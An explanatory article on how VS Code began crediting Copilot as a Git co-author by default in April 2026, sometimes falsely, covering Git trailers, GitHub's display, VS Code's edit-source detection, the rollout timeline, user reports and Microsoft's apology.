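# VS Code's false Copilot co-author credits on Git commits

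## Git commits, co-author lines and Copilot in VS Code

In April 2026, Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, began crediting its AI assistant Copilot by default as a co-author of users' Git commits, including some that contained no Copilot code. Version 1.110 had introduced the setting responsible in March, but left it off. Microsoft says the false credits began after version 1.117 turned it on. Version 1.119 turned it off again in May.

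The credit was a single line of text at the end of a Git commit message. Git is a program that records what changed in a software project, when, and under whose name. GitHub is a website that hosts Git projects and displays their history. Microsoft owns GitHub, which makes Copilot.

### What a commit stores

A Git commit is a saved version of a project. To make one, a programmer edits some files, picks the edits that belong together and writes a short message about them. Git then saves a full version of the project with those edits included. When someone asks to see what changed, Git compares that version with the one before. Git's documentation lists the required fields of a commit: the directory structure with the contents of every file, the ID of any preceding commit, an author and a time, a committer and a time, and a message.

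None of those fields records how the code was produced, so a line typed by a programmer looks the same in Git as one generated by an AI model. Anyone who wants the history to show the difference has to write it down, and the commit message is the easiest place to do so.

According to Git's *Viewing the Commit History*, the author is the person who originally wrote the work, and the committer is the person who last applied it. They are often the same person, but if a volunteer sends a correction to a project and a core member applies it, the volunteer is the author and the core member is the committer. Each field holds one name and one email address, while the commit message is free text of any length.

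Git accepts whatever author name the user supplies, so a person can commit under someone else's name (withblue.ink, 2020). Verifying where a commit came from requires a cryptographic signature, which Git's *Signing Your Work* covers. A signature ties the commit to the holder of a key but doesn't establish that the commit message is true, so a commit with a false co-author line can still have a valid signature.

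Git never changes a commit after creating it. It computes each commit's ID from the commit's contents, including the message, so the command for "amending" a commit creates a new one with a new ID. Removing an unwanted line from a commit message is therefore more awkward than removing one from an ordinary document.

### The co-author line

Here is a complete short commit message of the kind at issue:

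```
Fix date format in invoice export

Accounts in the United States received dates with the
day first. Use the account's own date format instead.

Co-authored-by: Copilot <copilot@github.com>
```

The first line summarizes the change, and the paragraph below it gives the reason. The last line, after a blank one, is the co-author line. It uses the name and address that heise online's *WTF* reproduced in its report on the incident.

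Programmers call a line like this a trailer. Git (2026) defines a trailer, in its simplest form, as a key and a value separated by a colon. Trailers sit in a block at the end of an otherwise free-form message, and the block must follow a blank line. An earlier version of Git's manual compared them to email headers. The best-known trailer is "Signed-off-by", and projects can invent others.

Git includes a command that adds trailers to a message and reads them back out. It parses only their format and doesn't check whether the person named exists, agreed to the credit or wrote any code. scivision's *Git trailer commit multiple authors* notes that Git has no built-in notion of co-authors, so the words "Co-authored-by" have no special meaning in Git. A user, or a program acting for the user, can put any name after the colon.

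This was a deliberate choice. In *co-authoring commits*, a thread on Git's mailing list, Ayaz (2015) asked whether Git could store more than one author per commit. Junio Hamano, who maintains Git, said no. He argued that a new co-author field would stay invisible until every Git program was updated to display it, and that users could not easily edit it or find it by searching messages. A "Co-authored-by" footer, he said, had none of these problems. Josh Triplett, another developer, replied that every tool that searches or counts by author would still have to be updated to read the footer. He had a point, because the footer counts as authorship only in software built to treat it that way.

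Theodore Ts'o, a Linux developer, raised another objection in the same thread that is more relevant to the 2026 VS Code case. He recalled a recent dispute at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. Some draft standards had listed people as co-authors without their permission, and those people were upset because their names seemed to signal agreement with the text. Ayaz answered that people could misuse other trailers in the same way. Ts'o was worried about the people whose names were added, whereas the VS Code complaints came from human authors who found a name added next to theirs.

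The convention is older than that discussion. Developers of Slicer, a medical imaging program, had been crediting one another with "Co-authored-by" trailers since 2013, according to *Commit message, collaborative work and acknowledgment*, a post on the project's forum. In *Add support for Co-authored-by*, Claes (2019) proposed adding an option for the trailer to Git's commit command and described the trailer as common "when people pair up", meaning when two programmers work together on the same code.

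Git's developers eventually defined the "Co-authored-by" trailer in *SubmittingPatches*, the project's guide for contributors. Soref, who added the definition, counted 121 uses of the trailer over three years, against 14,111 of "Signed-off-by". Under his definition, the trailer means that people "exchanged drafts of a patch before submitting it". The guide has a separate trailer, "Helped-by", for someone who suggested ideas without supplying the exact changes.

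That definition applies only to contributors to Git itself, and other projects use the line more loosely. But it shows that, before AI tools, the line meant a second person had contributed substantially to the text. An accepted suggestion that finishes a variable name doesn't meet that standard, though an agent that writes a whole module under a programmer's direction arguably comes close.

### How GitHub turns the line into a second author

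GitHub added support for the convention in January 2018 and began to credit every author named in the trailers, according to its *Commit together with co-authors* (2018). The credit appears in the pull request (a proposed change that others review before it joins the project) and in the contribution graph (the calendar of activity on a user's profile).

When a user uploads a commit, GitHub reads the trailers in its message and uses the email address in each one to identify an account. This match lets GitHub associate the commit with the co-author's account, according to Imperial College London's *Co-authoring Git commits* (2025). GitHub's *Creating a commit with multiple authors* and *Profile contributions reference* both specify that the commit counts as a contribution only if the account holder has registered that address. When the match succeeds, visitors see two profile pictures beside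 the commit, so they can tell it had a second author without opening the full message.

The co-author never has to confirm the credit. GitHub's current instructions, *Creating a commit with multiple authors or on behalf of an organization*, tell users to get the co-author's preferred email address, but this is only a courtesy and isn't technically required. mathspp's *Co-authored commits* explains how to find someone's address without asking, by adding ".patch" to the web address of one of their public commits. GitHub's display therefore looks more official than the evidence behind it, since two pictures side by side mean only that the commit message contains a correctly formed co-author line with a recognised address.

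The VS Code release that introduced the Copilot setting also added co-authors to the editor's "blame" tooltips. A programmer who hovers over a line of code to see who last changed it can now also see the co-authors listed in the commit's trailers.

### How Copilot contributes code in VS Code

Copilot can put code into a file in several ways, and they differ a good deal in how much of the work it does.

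Copilot's smallest contribution is the inline suggestion. As the user types, the editor shows suggested text in grey at the cursor, and the user accepts it with a key press or ignores it by typing on. The suggestion may be a whole function or just the last few characters of a word the user was already typing.

A next edit suggestion (NES) is a proposed change somewhere other than the cursor, which Copilot predicts from the user's recent edits. If someone renames a variable at the top of a file, for instance, Copilot may propose the matching change further down. At first these suggestions appeared near the cursor. The release notes for version 1.110, Visual Studio Code's *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026), describe an extension of their range to anywhere in the file, and a new control with which users choose between more suggestions and fewer but more relevant ones. (Despite its name,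 the February release came out on 4 March.)

With chat and agent edits, the user describes a task in ordinary language and Copilot writes the code. In agent mode, Copilot can search the project, change files and run terminal commands, and the user reviews the result. By version 1.110, agent mode could do everything the older "edit mode" did, and Microsoft hid edit mode by default. A commit that follows an agent session may consist almost entirely of generated code.

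The setting that controls the co-author line, `git.addAICoAuthor`, reflects this difference in scale. It has three possible values, which Visual Studio Code sets out in the same notes:

| Value | When VS Code adds the co-author line |
|---|---|
| `off` | Never |
| `chatAndAgent` | For code generated with Copilot Chat or agent mode |
| `all` | For all AI-generated code, including inline completions |

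With `chatAndAgent`, the co-author line marks commits for which somebody asked Copilot to write code, while with `all`, a single accepted completion is enough to add it. The line looks the same in both cases, so a reader cannot tell from it whether Copilot wrote the whole commit or part of a word. GitHub (2026) announced the feature in the last item of a short list of "related" productivity updates, below a redesigned menu for choosing AI models.

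Copilot can also write the commit message when a person wrote all the code. GitHub (2025) made this feature generally available on its website in October 2025. When a user changes a file in the site's editor, Copilot suggests a short summary of the change, and a label shows that Copilot generated the message. VS Code has a similar feature, through a button next to its message box. According to the release notes, the co-author line is for AI-generated code, so a generated message alone does not justify adding one.

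### The Source Control panel and the default

VS Code has a built-in Git extension that connects the editor to the Git program on the user's computer. The extension's Source Control panel lists the files that have changed since the last commit. The user selects the files to include, types a message into a box and presses a Commit button. The extension then passes the message and the selection to Git, which creates the commit.

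The co-author setting belongs to this extension. When the setting is on, VS Code adds the trailer as the user commits if it has detected AI-generated code in the changes (in April 2026 it sometimes did so wrongly). The user has already finished writing the message by then, so the message Git stores can end with a line that the user did not type and may first notice in the project's history or on GitHub.

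The setting applies only to commits made from within VS Code, so it does not add a co-author line to commits made with the command line or another Git program. Two colleagues could accept the same help from Copilot and leave different records because one pressed the Commit button and the other typed the command. Even without the problem of false co-author lines, a missing line is therefore poor evidence that a commit contains no AI-generated code.

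Whether a user was affected depended mostly on the setting's default, the value it has for people who never changed it. An editor update can change the default for all of those people at once, while anyone who has explicitly chosen a value keeps it. In March the default was already `off`, so users who did not want the co-author line had no reason to choose `off` themselves, and the later change applied to them as well. One user, quoted in Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs*, called it "a sudden breaking change" for anyone who intended never to have such trailers, and complained that it was not immediately visible. VS Code has so many users, most of whom have probably never looked at its Git settings, that changing this one default was enough to alter the commit histories of a great many projects.

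## How VS Code decided to add the co-author line

With the setting on, VS Code had to determine at each commit whether AI had produced any of the code. Git doesn't record how code was produced, but every change a user makes in VS Code passes through the editor, and by August 2025 Microsoft had started labelling each change with its source.

Suppose a programmer fixes the date format in an invoice export, typing nearly all of the fix by hand and accepting one missing comma from Copilot. The programmer then writes the commit message and presses the Commit button. Whether VS Code adds Copilot as a co-author depends on what the editor recorded about that comma and what the Git extension did with the record.

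### Labelling each edit

Microsoft's *Implements edit source tracking through proposed API* is a change to VS Code's own source code, made more than six months before the co-author setting was released. It attaches a short label to each edit, naming the operation behind it. The labels that matter here are:

| What happened | Label in the source code |
|---|---|
| The user typed a character | `cursor`, kind `type` |
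| The user pasted text | `cursor`, kind `paste` |
| The user accepted an inline suggestion | `inlineCompletionAccept` |
| The user accepted a next edit suggestion | `inlineCompletionAccept`, with `nes` set to true |
| A chat session edited the file | `Chat.applyEdits` |
| The small chat box inside the file edited it | `inlineChat.applyEdit` |
| VS Code reloaded the file from disk | `reloadFromDisk` |

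VS Code labels edits down to the single keystroke. An automated test in the same change types "abc" and checks that this produces three separate edits, each labelled as keyboard typing. So in the invoice example, every letter the programmer types gets a `cursor` label, and the accepted comma gets `inlineCompletionAccept`.

The label for an accepted suggestion can also hold the name of the extension (an add-on to the editor) that supplied it, an ID for the request that produced it, and a note of whether the user accepted only the next word or line. The extension's name matters most for this incident because extensions other than Copilot can offer inline suggestions too, and the main part of the label, `inlineCompletionAccept`, is the same for all of them.

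VS Code sends these labels only to extensions with access to a "proposed" interface, one that Microsoft has not yet finalized. In the interface's definition, Microsoft calls the label "the precise reason for the document change" and gives "inline-completion", "chat-edit" and "extension" as examples of sources.

The labels describe the operation more precisely than they identify who wrote the text, so AI-written code can get a label that doesn't mention AI. If a programmer copies a function from the chat panel into a file, the label is `paste`, just as it would be for code from a colleague's email. If an agent changes a file through a terminal command, the editor would presumably record a reload from disk, as it would after any other program changed the file.

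A label describes an event, and the text from that event may also be gone by the time the user commits. For example, someone can accept a suggestion, dislike it and rewrite the line by hand ten minutes later. To report correctly that a commit contains AI-generated code, VS Code would have to track which labelled text survived.

### What happens when the user presses Commit

The Git extension takes the message from the Source Control panel and, before creating the commit, appears to go through these steps:

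1. It reads `git.addAICoAuthor`. If the value is `off`, it leaves the message alone.
2. If the value is `chatAndAgent` or `all`, it asks whether the changes include AI edits of the kind that value covers.
3. If they do, it adds the co-author line to the end of the message.
4. It passes the message to Git, which creates the commit.

The source code confirms the first step. In the Git extension, `repository.ts` reads the setting and falls back to `off` if it has no value. An automated review later warned that this fallback no longer matched the new default. The third and fourth steps follow from the release notes and the commits users posted.

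The error occurred in the second step, which is also the hardest to confirm. The Git extension must distinguish chat edits from inline suggestions to treat `chatAndAgent` and `all` differently, and the edit labels make that distinction. The check therefore likely uses those labels or something derived from them. This is an inference, because the 2025 change used the labels for logging and offered them to extensions before the co-author feature existed.

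It is also unclear how VS Code treats a commit that includes only some of the changed files, or a suggestion that the user accepts and then undoes. Microsoft's published definitions of the setting don't cover these cases. If VS Code only records that a file once received an AI edit, it will credit Copilot even when none of Copilot's text remains in the commit. Tracking the surviving text would avoid this error.

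### What each value was meant to do

The values differ in which AI-generated code counts: none for `off`, code from Copilot Chat or agent mode for `chatAndAgent`, and any AI-generated code, including inline completions, for `all`. VS Code's *AI settings reference* gives nearly the same definitions as the release notes, and neither document sets a minimum amount of code.

Applied to five kinds of commit, the definitions give these intended results:

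| What the commit contains | `off` | `chatAndAgent` | `all` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only code the user typed by hand | No line | No line | No line |
| Typed code plus an ordinary, non-AI completion | No line | No line | No line |
| Typed code plus one comma accepted from Copilot | No line | No line | Line added |
| A function written by a Copilot agent | No line | Line added | Line added |
| Typed code with a message generated by Copilot | No line | No line | No line |

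An ordinary completion is one that the editor produces without AI. For example, if a program already contains a variable called `invoiceDate`, the editor can offer that name after the user types the first few letters. Code editors did this long before AI assistants existed, and it should not count as an AI contribution under any of the three values.

A generated commit message doesn't count either, because the setting covers only code. According to VS Code, Copilot doesn't make inline suggestions in the message box by default.

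The definition of `all` covers AI-generated code in general, but the co-author line names Copilot. The release that introduced the setting also expanded VS Code's support for Claude agents, which run Anthropic's agent software on a Copilot subscription. Crediting Copilot for code from these agents is defensible, though imprecise, because the code reaches the user through Copilot. If the code came from an unrelated company's extension, the definition would still require a co-author line, but a line naming Copilot would be false.

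### Credit for a single character

The invoice commit, with its one accepted comma, is the only row in the table where `chatAndAgent` and `all` give different results. It resembles a case reported on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. In *VS Code v1.117.0 automatically adds GitHub Copilot as your co author*, adithyassekhar complained that the editor had credited Copilot for their own work. They later found that accepting an inline suggestion was enough to trigger the line, even if it added "a single comma". Another user in the thread, dhimmel, got the line after Copilot's autocomplete changed one variable name.

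If the value was `all`, VS Code added the line as designed, because Copilot had supplied the character, the user had accepted it, and the definition of `all` includes inline completions of any size. dhimmel objected to the definition itself, writing "That is not coauthorship". By the definition's logic, every tool that automatically reformats code before a commit should list itself as a co-author.

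The comparison with formatters works for credit, since a formatter can alter hundreds of lines in a commit and nobody thinks of it as an author. It works less well if the co-author line is meant to warn readers about AI. Formatters follow fixed rules, so their output is predictable, while a language model can introduce a mistake in a single character. Maintainers of a project that bans AI-generated code might want to know about any amount of it. The problem was that VS Code used a line that means "this person helped write it" to convey something closer to "this commit may contain some AI output".

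Microsoft could have required a minimum number of accepted characters before VS Code added the co-author line. VS Code labels every edit and can record when a user accepts only one word of a suggestion, so it could also count the characters accepted. Any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, and people would argue about it, but even a very low one would have excluded a single comma.

VS Code's release notes, *Visual Studio Code 1.118* (2026), published on 29 April, described AI co-authoring as on by default "for chat and agent workflows". Anyone who read that would have expected the behaviour of `chatAndAgent`, under which an accepted comma doesn't count. But adithyassekhar and dhimmel saw the behaviour of `all`, so the credit for one comma was intended in the sense that it followed from that setting's definition.

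### The fault Microsoft admitted

The second complaint was that VS Code credited Copilot for code completions it hadn't supplied. Microsoft agreed that the editor was wrong, and the fault is tracked as issue 313064 in VS Code's public issue list. It could affect even people who had switched off all the built-in AI features. According to It's FOSS's *Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot as a Git Co-Author*, the fix changed the detection as well as the default.

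VS Code treated some commits in the second row of the table as though they belonged in the third. In these commits, the programmer had accepted a completion that didn't come from Copilot, but VS Code added the co-author line anyway. No threshold would fix this, because Copilot should get no credit for these commits.

The source code from 2025 suggests one way the false credits could have happened. When a user accepts an inline suggestion, VS Code builds a label that includes the extension that supplied it. VS Code passes this label to a function called `edit`, which forwards only the name `inlineCompletionAccept`. The next function builds a new label from that name alone. Code that reads this new label can detect that the user accepted an inline suggestion, but not whether Copilot supplied it.

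A second shortcut in Microsoft's code could mislabel edits. VS Code sometimes combines several edits into one event. If such an event has more than one label, the editor reports an internal error and sends extensions only the first label. A typed edit that followed an AI edit in the same event would then look like AI output to the extension.

Neither of these has been shown to have caused the April fault. Microsoft had months to fix both, and the check in the Git extension may have worked differently. The missing extension name would also explain only why Copilot got credit for another extension's inline suggestions, not why it got credit for an ordinary variable name picked from the editor's completion list, unless VS Code handles the two cases the same way. The code does show that, at least in 2025, the editor could lose the one piece of information that distinguishes Copilot's suggestions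 from all others.

### Why turning off AI features did not help

VS Code describes `chat.disableAIFeatures` as a setting that disables and hides built-in AI features, including chat and inline suggestions, and disables the Copilot extensions. It is off by default. According to It's FOSS, developers reported finding the co-author line even with the setting enabled.

Users who had disabled Copilot still got the co-author line because the detection wrongly found Copilot edits and the Git extension didn't check `chat.disableAIFeatures` before adding the line. Avoiding either fault would have prevented the false credit for these users.

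The second omission is easy to understand, though it reflects poorly on the testing. The setting turns off the features that generate text, but the co-author line comes from the Git extension, which works without AI. A developer adding the line could easily have assumed the setting was irrelevant. That distinction doesn't matter to someone who has turned off AI and then finds Copilot named as an author of their work.

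In April, the new co-author feature failed to respect `chat.disableAIFeatures`. Some months earlier, VS Code team member bpasero had described it on Hacker News as the single setting for opting out, but warned that now and then a new AI feature might "slip in" without respecting it, in which case the team would try to fix it quickly. In the same discussion, spartanatreyu argued that a master switch was of little use while Microsoft kept adding features under new settings every month. Another commenter asked whether spartanatreyu meant that new features would fail to respect the switch.

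Users still recommended the setting to one another during the incident. In adithyassekhar's thread, altbdoor suggested it as a way to disable all the Copilot trouble at once, adding "I sure hope it does all". Others recommended setting `git.addAICoAuthor` to `off`, which was safer because it stops the process at the first step, before the editor tries to detect anything.

### What the users' reports establish

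The reports seem to contradict one another, though in the best-known example one person changed their mind. The user adithyassekhar began the thread with "I don't even use copilot" and insisted that they had written the code themselves. Another commenter, bcye, replied that the line appeared only on commits where the user had accepted a Copilot completion. At first adithyassekhar doubted this, saying they could have sworn it had happened without autocomplete, but then they tried it and traced the line to an inline suggestion.

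There is no reason to think the first statement was dishonest. Copilot's inline suggestions and next edit suggestions are on by default in the current list of settings, and a monthly allowance of inline suggestions is free. Pressing Tab accepts them, just as it accepts ordinary completions. A person can easily do that all day and still sincerely say they don't use Copilot, because to them that means opening the chat panel and asking for something. Many other denials from April could have the same explanation. Without the edit history, it is hard to tell such a case from a real instance of the fault.

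In the revised account, adithyassekhar mentions a single comma in one comment and describes accepting a typo fix in a changelog, the file where a project lists what changed in each release, in another. This is odd because changelogs are usually plain text or Markdown (a simple format for documents), and Copilot's inline suggestions are off by default in both, according to VS Code. The poster may have turned them on or kept the changelog in another format, or the fix may have been a next edit suggestion, which has a separate setting. Otherwise, the fix might not have come from Copilot, in which case the poster's explanation would be wrong and this would be an example of the fault after all.

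In the closest thing to an experiment in the thread, bcye reported that the line did not appear when autocomplete was off or unused, and that generating a commit message with Copilot did not trigger it either. This matches the intended results in the first and last rows of the table. It is also evidence against the suggestion, in some of the angrier descriptions, that VS Code added the line to every commit.

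But the test doesn't rule out the fault that Microsoft later admitted. By "autocomplete" bcye meant Copilot's version, and they did not describe accepting a completion from any other source. A commit of purely hand-typed code would have had no co-author line even with the fault present. To expose the fault, a tester would have had to turn off Copilot, accept a completion from something else and then commit. The test was also one person's quick check, and the two-sentence report didn't give the version or the other settings.

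A report in GitHub discussion 194075 at first seems to conflict with the part of the test about messages. A developer had Copilot generate a commit message, deleted it, wrote a different one by hand and committed, but the commit still had the Copilot line. One possible explanation is that generating the message triggered the credit, and deleting the message didn't undo it.

That is possible, but bcye's result makes it less likely, and there is a simpler explanation. The Git extension decides whether to add the line based on changes to files, so the wording of the message makes no difference. If the developer had accepted a suggestion somewhere in the code, or if VS Code had mistaken another completion for one of Copilot's, the line would have appeared with any message. It's FOSS also describes the case, but not how the developer wrote the code in that commit. The report shows that replacing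 a generated message doesn't prevent the credit, but it can't show what caused the credit.

### Why the line was missing from the message box

The developer who rewrote the message checked the text before committing and replaced what they didn't want. The co-author line still appeared in the commit because it had never been in the message box.

The Git extension adds the co-author line after the user presses Commit, without showing the new message in the commit box for approval. It probably adds the line before Git saves the commit, since Git never changes an existing commit. It's FOSS says the line is added "after the commit finalizes", but that would require VS Code to replace the first commit with a second, which would be a roundabout method.

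There is a technical reason to leave the decision until late. The user can still edit the code or change which files to include until the commit, so VS Code can't determine earlier whether the commit will contain AI edits, and a line added to the message box early might have to be removed. However, the editor could have asked the user to confirm the completed message after they pressed Commit, or displayed a note beside the box whenever it was going to add a credit. Either would also have exposed the faulty detection much sooner, because people would have seen Copilot credited for code they had typed themselves.

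As it was, the Hacker News thread's original poster, adithyassekhar, noticed the line only after the commit had become part of a pull request.

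## How the default was switched on and then reversed

The co-author setting was off by default for seven weeks after its release. Microsoft then gave it three different defaults in three consecutive weekly releases.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Default in the newest release |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Version 1.110 introduces the setting | `off` |
| 16 April | Microsoft merges pull request 310226 | `off` |
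| 22 April | Version 1.117 starts reaching users | `all` |
| 27 April | Microsoft merges pull request 312880 | `all` |
| 29 April | Version 1.118 starts reaching users | `chatAndAgent` |
| 3 May | Microsoft merges pull request 313931 | `chatAndAgent` |
| 6 May | Version 1.119 starts reaching users | `off` |

The merge dates come from Penligent's *VS Code Copilot Co-Author*, a post on a vendor's blog. Merging a pull request adds it to the code from which Microsoft builds the next version, so most users noticed nothing until they got that version. People on Insiders, VS Code's nightly test build, get changes sooner and may have had the co-author line from about 17 April.

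VS Code rolled out 1.118 gradually, so at the end of April some people had `all` as their default and others had `chatAndAgent`. This probably explains why users still got the co-author line for a comma or a variable name when, according to the 1.118 notes, it was limited to chat and agent work. adithyassekhar's post names version 1.117.0, where the default was `all`, and others who complained that week may not have updated either.

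### Why version 1.110 is not to blame

Visual Studio Code introduced the co-author setting in version 1.110, and its March 2026 release notes listed the initial value as "off (default)". Users who installed that version and changed nothing therefore got no co-author line. Those who turned the setting on that month could have encountered the same faulty detection, if the fault already existed, but they had chosen to add the line. Some press coverage therefore starts the story seven weeks too early. TechRadar, for example, traced the credits to a change in March 2026, which points to version 1.110.

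Windows Central correctly reports that the setting was off in March and later changed to `all`, but the date it gives for the switch, 16 April, is when the change was merged. Reinhardt's *VS Code shipped 'Co-Authored-by Copilot' on every commit by default* says the change shipped that day, but version 1.117 came out six days later. EasyTool's *VS Code Copilot "Co-Authored-by" Commit Controversy* says the pull request was opened on 29 April, but by then Microsoft had already merged, released and narrowed the change.

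Anyone who searches a project's history for false credits, starting with commits from March, will include seven weeks when VS Code added the line only for people who had turned it on.

### The pull request and its review

Courtney Webster, a product manager at Microsoft, proposed the new default, and Dmitriy Vasyura of the VS Code team reviewed and merged it, according to It's FOSS. The process took about a day. Webster opened the pull request, titled "Enabling ai co author by default", on 15 April, according to Arthur's *VS Code Now Credits Copilot on Every Commit by Default*.

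Webster apparently gave no reasons. The Decoder's *Microsoft caught sneaking "Co-Authored-by Copilot" into VS Code commits* reports that a principal engineer approved the change without any description. EasyTool quotes a description, but it appears to be the overview that Penligent says the review process generated. Copilot automatically reviewed the pull request and may also have written that overview, which is the clearest account of what the change would do to people's commits.

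The change itself was tiny. The Git extension lists its settings in a file called `package.json`, with a default for each, and Webster changed the entry for `git.addAICoAuthor` from `off` to `all`. But the fallback in `repository.ts` was still `off`:

```
config.get('addAICoAuthor', 'off')
```

VS Code uses this fallback only when it finds no value for the setting anywhere, including in `package.json`.

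Copilot's automated reviewer pointed out that the two defaults no longer matched and suggested changing the fallback to `all` as well. Arthur quotes its warning of "unexpected behavior in contexts where the contributed configuration defaults aren't loaded", such as some tests.

This comment describes a different problem from the false credits, although Arthur calls it the most precise description of the "regardless of usage" problem in the whole review. The false credits came from the later check for AI edits. Copilot's suggestion would have made the code consistent but left that check unchanged. In an ordinary VS Code window, the default from `package.json` is available, so the fallback is never used. In the few places where the fallback did apply, it was `off` and VS Code added no co-author line, so the mismatch could only have reduced the number of these lines.

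Accounts differ on whether anyone took the suggestion. Arthur, writing in early May, says the pull request was still open and the comment unresolved. But Vasyura had merged the pull request more than two weeks earlier, so I would not put much weight on what Arthur says about the comment. Penligent reports that a later commit in the same pull request changed the fallback to `all`. Reinhardt describes a two-line change, which is consistent with one changed line in each file.

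The fallback very probably changed along with the main default, though this made no difference to ordinary users. The later pull requests are further evidence of the change. According to Penligent, Microsoft set both values to `off` on 3 May, which would have been unnecessary if the fallback had never changed.

Reviewers mainly see a pull request's changed lines, and these replaced one permitted value of the setting with another. The faulty detection was in code that the pull request didn't touch. Its mistakes had also had little chance to be noticed, because until then they could appear only in the commits of people who had turned the setting on. None of the accounts of the review mentions anyone testing for false credits or asking how Microsoft would tell users about the new default.

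### The retreat to chat and agent edits

Microsoft merged pull request 312880, which changed the default to `chatAndAgent`, five days after version 1.117 came out. Penligent calls this a partial retreat and says it followed feedback. The feedback can't have been the argument on Hacker News, which started a few days later. It probably wasn't the bug report about false credits, issue 313064, either. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in a single sequence, so the issue was opened after the pull request.

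That order suggests that Microsoft at first saw a problem of scope, with too many small completions counting as co-authorship. The narrower default fixed the case of the accepted comma. It should also have stopped many of the false credits, because any ordinary completion that VS Code misclassified as a Copilot inline suggestion no longer counted. But the Git extension still ignored `chat.disableAIFeatures`, and any edit misclassified as a chat edit would still have added a Copilot credit.

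### Whether Microsoft told users

It's FOSS reported that Microsoft made the switch without a release note or any other notice to users. That is correct for version 1.117, whose release notes of 22 April list better titles for terminal tabs, a minor TypeScript update and three settings for how chat responses appear on screen, but not the co-author default (Visual Studio Code, 2026).

The 1.118 notes did announce it a week later, under the heading "Copilot added as a Git co-author by default", with a pointer to the setting that controls it. According to the notes, VS Code "now enables" the feature for chat and agent workflows, which implied that it had been off until then. People on 1.117 had already had it for a week in a broader form, so the new version narrowed it for them. Someone who found a strange co-author line in a commit from 25 April could have read this note and wrongly concluded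 that the line came from chat or an agent.

The note was also easy to miss, because the page opens with six highlights and the co-author default isn't one of them. In a thread they started, adithyassekhar complained that there was no notice that the editor was adding the credit, and mytydev answered that the change was in the previous day's release notes. Someone1234 replied that "they knew what they were doing" and that the note was "buried" between two features that the highlights did link to.

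It is hard to prove intent from a page's layout, and a heading that contains both "Copilot" and "by default" suggests Microsoft wasn't trying to hide the change. Still, all six highlights are things Microsoft could expect users to welcome, and a change to what the editor writes in everyone's commits should have been among them. The answer from mytydev also didn't help the original poster much, because they were using 1.117 and that version's notes didn't mention the subject.

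Microsoft was no more open about the reversal. Visual Studio Code (2026) published the version 1.119 release notes on 6 May, after news sites had covered the affair, but left out the return to `off`. Anyone who relied on the co-author line would have lost it without being told.

### The reaction on Hacker News and GitHub

The thread by adithyassekhar, from about 30 April, got 94 points (roughly votes) on Hacker News. On 2 May another user, indrora, posted a link to pull request 310226 with the headline "VS Code inserting 'Co-Authored-by Copilot' into commits regardless of usage", which got more attention. A copy of the site by frontpage shows this post with 330 points and 152 comments after two hours, compared with 307 points after four hours for a new version of the game NetHack on the same page.

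By 4 May the thread had 1,458 points and 805 comments, according to EasyTool. Reinhardt later counted 1,499 points and 840 comments, so most of the attention came within two days. These counts reflect how much this annoyed programmers on one website, but they can't be used to estimate how many commits carried a false credit.

The headline's "regardless of usage" overstated the evidence, and some writers exaggerated further. Arthur wrote that the value `all` meant all commits, but it meant all kinds of AI-generated code. heise online simplified in the opposite direction by describing the intended behaviour, in which the credit appeared only when the programmer had used Copilot.

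People commented under the pull request on GitHub. Penligent quotes one who called it "crazy" to make this the default without notifying users, and another who had disabled the AI features but still found the line in most commits. GitHub's record shows that the discussion was later locked, and The Decoder reports that the stated reason was spam.

Some commenters liked the idea of a label and objected only to false ones. In frontpage's copy of the main thread, awesome_dude welcomes the tag on commits an AI has worked on, for transparency. JoshTriplett, who has the same name as the developer in the 2015 discussion of co-author footers, calls it "a useful warning label" as long as the editor doesn't add it to code that no AI wrote.

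### Vasyura's apology

Vasyura answered on both sites. Windows Central reports that on Hacker News he apologized as the person who had approved the pull request. *Microsoft Apologizes for Enabling AI Co-Author by Default in VS Code* presents this as Microsoft's apology, but it was a comment by one engineer, and the company's fuller statement came later.

Vasyura's comment on GitHub, reproduced in FreeBSD Forums' *VS Code inserting 'Co-Authored-by Copilot' into commits regardless of usage*, is shorter and more technical. He apologized for "the regression" and said he would work on a fix for version 1.119. He said the feature should never have been active when `chat.disableAIFeatures` was on, should not have credited AI for changes AI hadn't made, and needed more tests before any change to the default.

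The title of the pull request shows that Microsoft meant to turn the line on, so the new default was not a "regression", the programmers' term for something that worked until an update broke it. TechRadar found it unclear whether the behaviour had been intended. By Vasyura's account, Microsoft did not mean to credit Copilot for other people's work.

One reader on FreeBSD Forums thought it "impossible" that any testing had missed the fault. That is too strong, because a tester who used Copilot all day would have seen co-author lines where they belonged. But checking a new AI feature with the AI features switched off is an obvious test, and either nobody ran it or nobody acted on the result. Another reader asked about the commits that already had the line, which a new default would not correct. Forum members also noticed that Vasyura's point about tests implied that Microsoft meant to change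 the default again.

### The dispute over motive

On Hacker News, Vasyura denied any "ill intent by evil corporation" and attributed the change to "a desire to support functionality that some customers expect of VS Code". He pointed out that other tools do the same. lightdot quoted him and asked what metric Microsoft had used to find out what users expected, and whether he had discussed the messages with the legal department. None of the coverage reports an answer.

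At least one other tool, Anthropic's Claude, also adds signatures to commits, and commenters in both threads describe switching them off or trying to block them. Customer demand is also plausible. Penligent argues that security teams investigating an incident need to know which commits contain AI-generated code and whether a person reviewed it. In the same post, Penligent describes a run of security flaws in Copilot and Microsoft's code editors in early 2026, but finds no proof that the pull request was a response to them.

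However, customers who wanted the line had been able to turn it on since March. Their demand explains why the setting existed, but not why it was turned on for everyone else. Arthur, otherwise a harsh critic, gives the best argument for a default, which is that busy developers forget to opt in, so a voluntary label will be missing from many of the commits it was meant for. That is a reasonable argument for making `chatAndAgent` the default, but a poor one for `all`. The comparison with Claude is also a poor argument for `all`, since people who use Claude to write code have generally asked it to.

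The Decoder reports that many users suspected Microsoft of wanting to inflate Copilot's usage figures. In frontpage's copy of the main thread, blaze33 guessed that someone had a performance target for the percentage of commits co-authored by Copilot. Others saw the co-author line as advertising and compared it to "Sent from my iPhone" at the end of an email. SwellJoe doubted that the advertising would work, because many project maintainers are wary of AI-written code and the label might put people off using Copilot.

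The evidence for the theory is circumstantial. A product manager proposed the change, apparently without giving a reason, and chose the broadest value available. Microsoft left the change out of the first release notes. Someone trying to raise a metric might act this way, but so might someone who thought the change too minor to explain. Nobody in these discussions produced an internal document or a Microsoft statistic based on co-author lines.

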